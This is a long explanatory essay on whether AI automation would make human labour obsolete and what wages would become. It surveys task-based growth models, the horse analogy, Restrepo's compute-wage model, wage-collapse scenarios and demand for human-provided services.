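American history gives a rough check on the model. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Labour's share of income was 65 percent in 1950 and 67 percent in 2000, then fell to 58 percent by 2023. The task figures are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti obtained them by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one. But even if the figures are far off, machines took over many tasks while workers kept most of their share of income.

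Most studies of AI and work measure progress in automating tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 the best models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time. These results are evidence of what AI can do, but they do not show how close human labour is to obsolescence, because the study leaves out physical work and tasks that language models cannot attempt. The bottlenecks to full automation are likely to be in that excluded work.

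*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that scores for whole occupations can hide differences between the tasks within an occupation, and changing the mix of tasks is one of the main ways that jobs adapt. Two occupations could each score 80 percent, but the remaining fifth could be essential in one and trivial in the other. Employment might then grow in the first, while the second might disappear.

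Measuring whether human labour is becoming obsolete would require tracking the tasks that machines still cannot do and how much output depends on them. Even that might give little warning. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past trends, a future in which a few tasks always require humans looks the same for 75 years as one in which machines can eventually do every task.

### What unlimited software would be worth

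Jones's best-known example of a weak link is software. It makes up about 2 percent of American output, and he calculates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. In the journey comparison, software is a stage that takes 2 percent of the time. A driver who skips it finishes in 98 percent of the time, so the average speed rises by only about 2 percent (1 / 0.98 ≈ 1.02).

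The figure assumes that programmers produce nothing else once software is free, because Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the output of every other task fixed, "assuming no other changes". If the programmers moved to other work, along with their computers and offices, and were equally useful there, the output of every other task would also rise by about 2 percent. The total gain would then be a factor of 1 / 0.98², or about 4 percent, as in Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, where workers move freely.

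Moving displaced workers into other jobs adds little to output when only software is automated, but it adds more as machines take over a larger share of work. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, which they put at a third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, they calculate that output would rise by only 18 percent if the displaced workers did not take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and became equally productive there, the gain would be about 78 percent. The real figure would probably be somewhere in between, since an accountant can learn to wire a house or look after children, but retraining takes time and the accountant might not do the new job very well.

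The calculation also assumes a fixed list of tasks that machines can do, although unlimited software would surely help them take over more. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti's full growth model. In that model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks according to a general rule, whereas real inventors would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. For example, if nursing were the last task holding back the economy, a machine that could do it would be extremely valuable.

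History gives the weak-link view some support. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist asks whether someone in 1970 who knew this growth in computing power was coming would have expected most workers to become obsolete. Many people probably would have, and they would have been wrong. The comparison is less reassuring about AI, because earlier computers, however fast, still needed a person to decide what to calculate.

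Who is still needed also depends on whether workers can move to the tasks machines cannot do. Suppose machines can do 90 percent of tasks, and only a tenth of workers have the skills for the rest. The other workers cannot help with the remaining tasks, which limit output, so output can rise to only 10 times its old level instead of 100. If machines are unlimited, the labour share of income is almost 100 percent, but all of it goes to that tenth of workers, and the rest are obsolete.

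Trammell and Korinek discuss a milder form of this problem. Workers whose occupation loses out to machines can still gain in the long run if they can move to occupations where pay is rising, but not if those occupations require skills they cannot learn. The weak-link argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that human labour as a whole would still be needed than for the claim that most people's labour would be.

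### Would new tasks keep people employed?

Economists who doubt that labour will become obsolete often argue that the list of tasks is not fixed. Nobody in 1950 worked as a web developer or a data scientist. Trammell and Korinek, citing Acemoglu and Restrepo and later work by Autor and colleagues, accept that such new work has offset part of the effect of automation. They warn that people who extrapolate from a list of today's tasks may greatly underestimate how far away full automation is. If machines can do 90 of 100 tasks and ten new tasks appear that only people can do, the share machines can do falls to 90 of 110, or 82 percent, even though the machines are as capable as before.

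It is often unclear whether a task is really new. Trammell and Korinek suggest that most modern office professions could count as specialised branches of what people once called "scribe" or "philosopher". Jones and Tonetti go further and leave new tasks out of their model. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, so each invention is a new procedure for an old task. Jones and Tonetti also have a technical reason, since an extra essential task can hold back output in a weak-link economy, and adding it could therefore make the economy poorer.

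The main difficulty with the reply that people will move to new tasks is that they have a limited set of physical and mental abilities. Every task a person can do, including those nobody has thought of yet, draws on some combination of these abilities. A machine with all of them could therefore do both the old tasks and the new ones. Trammell and Korinek conclude that once there are enough such machines, new tasks no longer protect labour's share of income.

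Past experience can't refute the claim that AI would make human labour obsolete, because no earlier machine had every human ability. When power looms replaced hand weavers, a weaver could learn to inspect cloth or keep accounts, but a loom could not. New tasks went to people because only people could learn them. If AI can learn them too, people would have at most a temporary advantage. An employer has to train each new person separately, but could train one AI system and then run as many copies as the available compute allows.

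The argument leaves some room for human work. A machine that can do a new task may still cost more than a person, and customers may prefer a human for some services, such as childcare or religious ceremonies. The argument also applies only to machines with the full set of abilities. If robots remained clumsy while AI became excellent at office work, new human tasks would tend to appear wherever dexterity mattered, and the historical pattern could continue for a long time.

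### Could a laboratory milestone suddenly end human work?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a detailed case against sudden obsolescence in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that nothing an AI company achieves in a laboratory will put everyone out of work, even building an AI system that designs its own successor. He considers AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, but expects its economic effects to take decades because the main obstacles are outside the laboratory.

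Narayanan's chief example is software engineering, which he divides into three layers. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver a product they can take responsibility for. AI mainly speeds up the middle layer, which he puts at perhaps a third of the work. Because the other two layers are weak links, an engineer who hands that third entirely to AI, and spends as long as before on the rest of each project, can finish only 1.5 times as many projects. Narayanan thinks the first and last layers may be growing, as people spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them.

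Narayanan also separates capability from reliability. An AI agent that is right 70 percent of the time might always succeed on seven kinds of task out of ten, so an employer could safely give it those seven. Or it might fail unpredictably at any of them and be hard to use without supervision. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Other obstacles include fitting AI into existing systems, giving it the unwritten knowledge of professions such as medicine, and changing regulations. Some delays do not depend on intelligence, such as clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years.

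The best answer to Narayanan is that many of these obstacles are tasks. Employers already pay people to connect software systems, collect unwritten knowledge, test products and draft new regulations, and an AI system with every human ability could do this work too. A hospital does not redesign itself before hiring a doctor, because the doctor learns how the place works by asking colleagues, and a sufficiently capable AI could do the same. Narayanan's prediction that people will move from building to evaluation is a version of the new-task reply and has the same limit, since it holds only as long as people are better or cheaper evaluators than machines.

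Mertens and colleagues found that AI improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in which it masters a narrow group of tasks. This supports Narayanan, since steady progress makes a sudden collapse of work less likely. But if progress is broad, the remaining human tasks may also be automated at around the same time, leaving displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come early enough for growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

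Even such a machine would have to wait for clinical trials, factories and changes in the law. Narayanan is therefore probably right that human work would not end within months of a laboratory result. However, these delays would not necessarily keep people employed. A law that requires a human doctor's signature preserves a job, but a ten-year trial holds up a drug whether people or machines run it. Narayanan's claim is about suddenness, and he allows that people might be unable to stay ahead of AI in some distant future. Even without a sudden change, most people's labour could become unnecessary over thirty years.

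### Machines at every task by 2047, or every occupation by 2116

The difference between tasks and jobs also affects forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another asked when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

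The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and that every occupation could be automated by 2116. This is very odd, because machines that can do the first should also be able to do the second, or be close to it. The gap also appeared in the first round of the survey, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the chance of automating every occupation would not reach 50% until 122 years after that survey.

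| Survey year | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that machines would take over late. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "every task". Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

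The forecast also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. When it asked for the year by which machines had a 50 percent chance of doing every task, the answer was 17 years away. When it named particular years and asked for the probability of success by each, the answer was 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. These wording effects are larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which drew much more attention. Quoting 2047 as the date when machines will be able to do all work, or 2116 as a reason not to worry, therefore relies heavily on how the question was worded.

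The respondents' expertise did not necessarily help them judge which jobs would go last. They most often suggested computer and mathematical work, but less than three years later Jones and Tonetti described software as one of the first industries that people expect AI to largely automate. Neither question covered how many machines there would be, so neither date is strictly a forecast of labour obsolescence.

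These figures reflect opinion in late 2023. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, published a reanalysis of the same data in December 2024 and an explanation of its methods in October 2025, but its list of posts from early 2026 includes no results from a newer round. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, reports a much earlier date. People who took the project's 2025 forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. They were not a sample of published AI researchers, and their question left out physical work, so someone could answer 2030 and still expect humans to work as plumbers in 2040.

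## If machines could do all work, what would human labour be paid?

Full automation alone would not reduce pay to zero, because human labour is worth something as long as machine time is scarce. Its value would depend on how many machines there are, what else they could do, and whether people and machines compete for the same land, energy and tools.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists who expect people to keep working often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Suppose an AI system can draft 10 contracts or translate 100 pages a day, while a person can draft one contract or translate two pages. The AI is better at both. But in the time each needs to draft one contract, the AI could translate 10 pages and the person only two. If the person takes over one contract, the AI can translate 10 more pages.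 Any payment worth between two and 10 pages leaves both sides better off.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that pay will be enough to live on. If machine translation is so plentiful that a page sells for 10p, a day's work on the contract earns at most £1. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, points out that pay can be too low to buy food even when the principle holds. Employing someone also has costs besides pay, such as a desk and a colleague to check for mistakes. If those come to more than £1 a day, no employer will offer the job at any positive wage.

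### What happened to the horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but their role in farming shrank until tractors replaced them all. The economist Wassily Leontief repeatedly compared workers to horses, and in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) he expected the human role in production to shrink in the same way.

For a long time new technology created as much work for horses as it took away. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives examples. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, but cheaper transport increased the amount of freight, and demand for horses held up. When the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working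 in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Then cars and tractors arrived, and by 1960 only three million horses were left.

Comparative advantage did not keep horses employed, because keeping a horse costs money. In an example from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a tractor beats a horse at both ploughing and haulage, but by a wider margin at haulage. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to carry an extra ton of goods ten miles. If that trip earns less than the horse's daily keep, the owner is better off without the horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't change the outcome. The post suggests that other costs, such as shelter,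 vets and the farmer's time, stayed much the same.

Leontief noted in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that if the harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls, the harvest per horse rises. The measured "productivity" of horses therefore rose while tractors were replacing them. For the same reason, rising output per worker does not show that workers are safe from replacement.

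Leontief's warning about people has not come true so far. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 but has generally been far lower since, and median pay has not fallen as he feared. The comparison could still hold, since horses also stayed in use through every invention until a general substitute for them appeared. But a horse's owner has to cover its full upkeep, while an employer pays only a wage, so a person with savings or a pension might keep working for less than it costs to live. Trammell and Korinek add that total spending on horses has gone up and down since motor vehicles arrived but has not approached zero. Many of the remaining horses work in racing and riding, where customers want a horse, and people might likewise keep some jobs because customers want a human.

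### Restrepo's model: pay measured in compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn once machines can do all work. He assumes that people develop AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that compute, which in his model can include the energy and machinery that physical work needs, keeps growing without limit. Under these assumptions all work could be automated, but automating some tasks may not be worthwhile because they need so much compute that it is better used elsewhere.

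Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay the same size while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

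Restrepo's first result is that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Suppose machines produced all the energy and people grew all the food. As compute grew, energy would become ever more plentiful while the supply of food stayed the same. Eventually another unit of compute would be worth far more in farming, so machines would start farming too. This is consistent with comparative advantage, even though that theory suggests that machines and people should specialise. Restrepo notes that even in Ricardo's theory, a sufficiently large country, which is the role machines play in Restrepo's model, produces both goods and its costs determine their relative price.

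Once machines take part in every kind of work, a worker is worth the compute that the worker saves. If everything is bottleneck work, output becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount of compute needed to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Total wages are A × H. Suppose A is 1 and human work is worth 100 units of compute:

| Compute (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
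|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Pay stays the same throughout, but labour's share of income falls from half to a hundredth. The last column also gives the fraction of output that would disappear if everybody stopped working, because human work is added to machine work. Labour becomes dispensable as compute grows, and here, unlike in the earlier power station example, the labour share measures this correctly.

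Individual pay follows the same rule. Suppose someone can either review contracts, which would take a machine one unit of compute a day, or repair roofs, which would take 50. That person would earn the most by repairing roofs, with daily pay equal to the value of 50 units of compute. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than the value of the compute needed to automate it, since otherwise it would be automated. Such work could provide stable jobs, but not ever-rising pay.

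Restrepo therefore rejects the claim that people's skills would become worthless, writing that "AGI does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them." But he also accepts that human labour would become obsolete in the strict sense. If half of all people stopped working today, he says, the economy would collapse, but with AGI "we would not be missed". These views are compatible because a person can earn a good wage in an economy so large that their work makes almost no difference to it.

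Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on maths, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But in Restrepo's model, a fall in the compute needed for work does not reduce this wage if it affects all tasks equally. If every task needs half as much compute, each unit of compute produces twice as much and is worth twice as much, so the value of the compute a worker saves is unchanged. Workers lose if the compute needed for their own tasks falls faster than the compute needed for other people's.

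### Could workers as a group lose?

Restrepo also offers a proof that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AGI. Suppose the average worker earned £40,000 a year before AGI. If a representative hundred workers left the AGI economy and worked with each other in the old way, in a "no-AGI zone", they would produce £4 million a year. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If average pay had fallen to £30,000, that loss would be only £3 million, so setting up the zone would increase total output by £1 million. But the model assumes that competitive markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so no such gain can exist, and average pay must be at least £40,000.

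The proof depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. Suppose each worker in the zone also needs a plot of land, and that before AGI the plot produced £45,000 worth of food and cost £5,000 in rent, leaving £40,000. If a data centre company now offers £43,000 a year for the plot, the worker must match that to keep it and is left with £2,000. Energy could become too expensive for the zone in the same way. Restrepo accepts this limit but thinks its effect would be modest, partly because AGI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and land rents together still cannot fall. In the example they still total £45,000, but a worker who owns no land keeps only £2,000 of that.

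The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the proof on their podcast. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, they object that AI could use up the resources the zone needs, and that investors may stop paying for equipment that makes people productive because machines offer a better return. Fradkin called it ridiculous to think that people could simply rebuild their old economy. Even so, when they first gave odds that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than now, Benzell said 70 percent and Fradkin about 80.

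Restrepo's proof compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but today's workers already gain from a great deal of automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) therefore call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their published comments on his paper. They cite research showing that wages fall when machines mainly take over the tasks that need the most expertise. They also doubt that pay would still match what workers add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

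### When pay rises, stagnates or falls

Almost every economic model agrees that full automation would greatly increase output and reduce labour's share of it. As pay per person depends on both, it can go either way. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell shows that the result depends on two things. One is how closely machines substitute for people, and the other is what happens to output when every input doubles. If output also doubles, the economy has constant returns to scale. If it less than doubles, for instance because land is limited, returns are decreasing. The table gives the effect on pay of having far more machines, or more productive ones:

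| | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | Could rise or fall | Falls |
| Constant returns | Rises | Could rise or fall |
| Increasing returns | Rises | Rises |

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, pay returns to its old level once there are enough new buildings and tools for everyone. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trading with each other, and total pay for the existing population rises.

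Even slight differences between people and machines can raise pay a great deal. One of Trammell's examples is the rule

output = (√machines + √workers)²

With one worker and one unit of machinery, output is 4 and the worker earns 2. With 10,000 units of machinery, output is 10,201 and the worker earns 101. Pay rises about fiftyfold, while labour's share of output falls from half to about 1 percent. Machines alone can produce nearly all of the output, but they don't fully replace what a person adds. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses a different model with constant returns and estimates that further automation would now raise average wages even as labour's share of income fell.

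Trammell thinks a day's pay could buy as much as before even if a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Pay might fall to that price, but the price of goods would fall with it, because the same kilowatt-hour could produce a day's worth of goods. In Trammell's view, people who expect pay to collapse often overlook this fall in prices. Robots would lower what pay can buy only if the economy as a whole has decreasing returns, or if robots attract investment away from people.

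In the second case, a factory owner can spend money either on tools for workers or on robots that need no workers. As robots improve, more money goes to robots, and workers have fewer and older tools. A commenter on the horse post describes a similar change, in which cities rebuilt their roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse. In Trammell and Korinek's version, if a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people would normally go to the owners of tools, pay rises only when technology for human workers improves more than half as fast as robots do. They estimate that this technology usually improves by about 2 percent a year. If that continued while robots improved by 10 percent a year, pay would fall by about 3 percent a year.

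Limited natural resources are a weaker threat to pay for now. Their owners currently receive less than 5 percent of income, and people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. In one of Trammell and Korinek's equations, if resources receive 5 percent of income and only machines improve, pay keeps rising as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. Most estimates today are below 1. But if machines and people were perfect substitutes, pay would fall.

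### Korinek and Suh: pay rises and then collapses

Pay may rise for much of the way to full automation and then fall sharply. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses the task model described earlier, with a limited stock of machines and other capital. When machines take over a task, output grows, which raises pay. But the workers who used to do it crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers pay. The growth in output has the larger effect early on, but crowding outweighs it near the end. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, pay rises until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drops by about 85 percent before they can do 91 percent. From that point some people compete directly with machines, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

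More investment can delay the fall or reverse it, because it increases the amount of machinery that each worker complements. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | Pay |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keeps rising, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
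| Machines can do every task after 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Rapid automation, but some tasks stay out of reach for much longer | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

In the two scenarios with full automation, their numbers imply that pay ends up at about 36 percent of its starting level, while output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. The final wage is what workers would earn in an economy where machines could do no tasks. Restrepo's proof is consistent with this collapse in pay because workers can end up no worse off than before automation began and still lose almost two-thirds of what they earn today.

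The prediction that wages would rise and then fall is more reliable than any estimate of their final level. Trammell argues that no particular wage follows from current data, because economists can extend today's production function to full automation in many ways, and each gives a different answer. He says he confirmed this with Korinek. In their joint survey, the two make the same point and accept that pay may fall, but say this depends on exactly how the transition happens.

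Pay does worse when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. If the resource's owners receive a tenth of income, pay peaks after about ten years even in the slow first scenario. Korinek and Suh also find that deliberately slowing automation could raise pay considerably, but would reduce output by a growing fraction.

### Most workers can lose while average pay rises

These results concern average or total pay, which may hide large differences between people. Korinek and Suh also consider a case in which some workers' skills are harder to automate than others'. In that case, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more, while automation sharply reduces the value of most other people's work.

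Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find a similar pattern in the number of jobs. In their model, a job needs a person as long as at least one of its tasks does. Close to full automation, total pay can shrink because fewer jobs need people, while average pay in the remaining jobs stays level or rises. Statistics that cover only people in work could then show steady or rising pay even if most people had no work.

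*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which a person who is good at coordination can earn more than an AI that is far better at every kind of production, because good coordination makes the whole team more productive. One simulation includes ten good producers for each good coordinator. As AI improves, the producers leave employment, while the coordinators move into teams of AI systems and keep working at lower pay. This result assumes that people stay better than AI at coordination, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

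### Barnett's case for pay below subsistence

Barnett's argument that pay could fall below subsistence depends on decreasing returns. He thinks that in the short run AI systems could multiply much faster than the factories, roads and equipment they need. The world's supply of computing power regularly doubles within a few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. If the number of workers, human and artificial, grows much faster than the supply of these things, each worker adds less to output and earns less.

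He thinks this short-run fall may not happen, because AI could also speed up construction and research. Pay could, in his view, keep rising for many years after AGI as long as technology improves quickly enough. But technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, land and energy will become the limits, as land was before the industrial revolution, when population growth kept most people close to subsistence.

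In that earlier world, pay could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died and labour became scarcer. Machines that can do all human work remove this floor. Their numbers can keep growing as long as each one earns enough to cover its own energy and hardware, which may cost much less than keeping a person alive. Their demand for land could also raise its price until food became too expensive for people who live on their wages.

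Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and about two in three before 2125. These are personal judgements, not outputs of a model, and they take into account laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer people. The argument for a long-run fall in wages is stronger than the argument for a short-run one, because land and energy are limited, while a shortage of equipment might last only until more is built. But limits on land and energy do not explain why pay should collapse within 20 years, when natural resources still receive only a small share of income.

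Barnett and Trammell agree about most of the theory. Barnett commented on Trammell's post that they had identified almost the same conditions for falling pay, and that he finds them fairly plausible. Trammell replied that he might be even more pessimistic about wages, because investors could move capital away from uses that help workers. This could reduce pay even if land never became scarce.

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation would probably make most people much better off even if wages collapsed, because wages are only one source of income. It was published by Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. Whether the other income would reach everyone is a separate question.

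### A gradual change or a sudden one

How abruptly pay changes depends on what limits automation. Restrepo compares two extremes. If compute is the limit, people know how to automate a task before they have enough chips to make it worthwhile. If algorithms are the limit, chips are plentiful and machines take over each task as soon as someone works out how to automate it.

Paralegals, for example, might summarise documents, interview witnesses and prepare court files. If the supply of compute limits automation, machines first take over the task that needs the least compute, perhaps the summaries. Paralegals' pay dips while they gradually move to the other two tasks, then recovers. Machines start on the last task only when pay has risen to the cost of the compute needed to do it, so pay does not drop suddenly. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

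If a lack of algorithms is what limits automation, pay can change abruptly with each breakthrough. Paralegals may earn a large premium while only they can prepare court files, because everything else in the process has become cheap. When a program can prepare the files, the premium disappears immediately and the paralegals have no other task to move to. Two workers with similar pay could therefore have very different futures, depending on which breakthrough came first.

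Recent estimates of AI capacity don't clearly favour either case. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading AI system at once, or billions of copies of more efficient open models. More than three billion people work, so compute would be a serious limit if only the leading systems could replace them. If the efficient models became good enough to do so, algorithms would be the main limit.

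Computing capacity is also growing quickly. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the stock of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. They calculate that the stock in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain. Matching three billion workers would take 300 times as much computing capacity, or about seven more years of growth at that pace. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are a thousand times higher than theirs, which would add about eight years. These estimates don't include the robots needed for physical work.

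Physical work may need far more compute than cognitive work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends Restrepo's model with Hans Moravec's observation that moving and handling objects is harder for machines than many tasks people consider intellectually difficult. In the paper's example, compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years, and labour's share of income falls to half. They can do all physical work only after 92 years, when labour's share falls to zero. If compute instead doubled every ten months, machines would reach these points after about three and 22 years. Labour would keep a share permanently only if compute stopped growing or if some essential physical work could never be automated, which contradicts Restrepo's first premise.

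Thompson and colleagues think growth in compute may well slow down. The computing power a dollar could buy in ordinary processors grew by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. The specialised chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. The three economists also cite a study of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper than machines for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI measured is much faster, but it covers tests in maths, science and games, not the cost of installing cameras and software in a particular bakery.

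Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two transitions, in which a shortage of compute delays the automation of some tasks and a lack of capabilities delays others. Total wages could then rise steadily while people in one occupation after another suddenly lost much of their pay.

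## Would people still pay for work because a human does it?

Buyers of some services clearly care who provides them, though most models of wages under full automation assume that buyers care only about the product. The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of chess in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Computers have long played better than people, but people spend more to watch human players than to watch programs. A machine can't supply a game played by humans, however capable it becomes.

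Buyers may want a human for the contact or the performance itself, as in childcare, sport or a religious service. They may also want human work for status, because its supply is limited. In other cases the law, or a shared sense of legitimacy, requires a person, such as a judge or an elected legislator. Trammell and Korinek summarise Anton Korinek's list of work that could survive full automation, which includes services that depend on human connection, sport and the arts, religious services, and human oversight of AI as the final arbiter of values. The cost of compute caps pay for what Restrepo calls supplementary work, but that cap doesn't apply to work that a machine cannot supply at any price.

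### How cheap machines could raise labour's share

Trammell shows with a simple model that even a mild taste for human work could make labour's share of income rise. A person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, L is the quantity of human services, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people could live well without any human services. But the number of machines can grow, while the number of people who can provide services stays roughly fixed.

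Prices depend on the value of one more unit, which is 10 × e^(−K) for machine-made goods. If L stays at 1, one more unit of human service is always worth about 0.37, and the model gives these results:

| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more unit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 99% |

Pay rises too. One unit of human service trades for a tenth of a unit of machine-made goods in the first row and about 810 units in the last. By then, people have so many machine-made goods that they would give up almost nothing for more, but they value another concert as much as before.

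Labour's share grows only if the value people place on an extra machine-made good eventually falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles. If it falls by exactly half, labour's share stays constant, and if it falls by less, labour's share shrinks.

### Imas's relational sector and Trammell's doubts

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value comes partly from a human's involvement. In a June 2026 discussion with Trammell, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the example of a doctor. If patients will pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support, the job is relational, even if machines do everything else.

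In *What will be scarce?*, Imas starts with the history of farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2 percent do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. If AI makes everyone richer, Imas expects spending in general to shift toward categories like these. He claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's share of income will rise or even hold steady.

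Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The example is weaker than it looks because the chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats, and only the notes need a human.

Trammell's main objection is that machines will also supply things that do not exist yet. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1 percent of the American economy, with wages in that sector making up less than 0.6 percent. Similarly, original Coca-Cola fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today. Its maker could limit supply to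 keep the price up, but rivals kept launching new drinks. Trammell expects intelligent machines to invent new products faster than people ever have.

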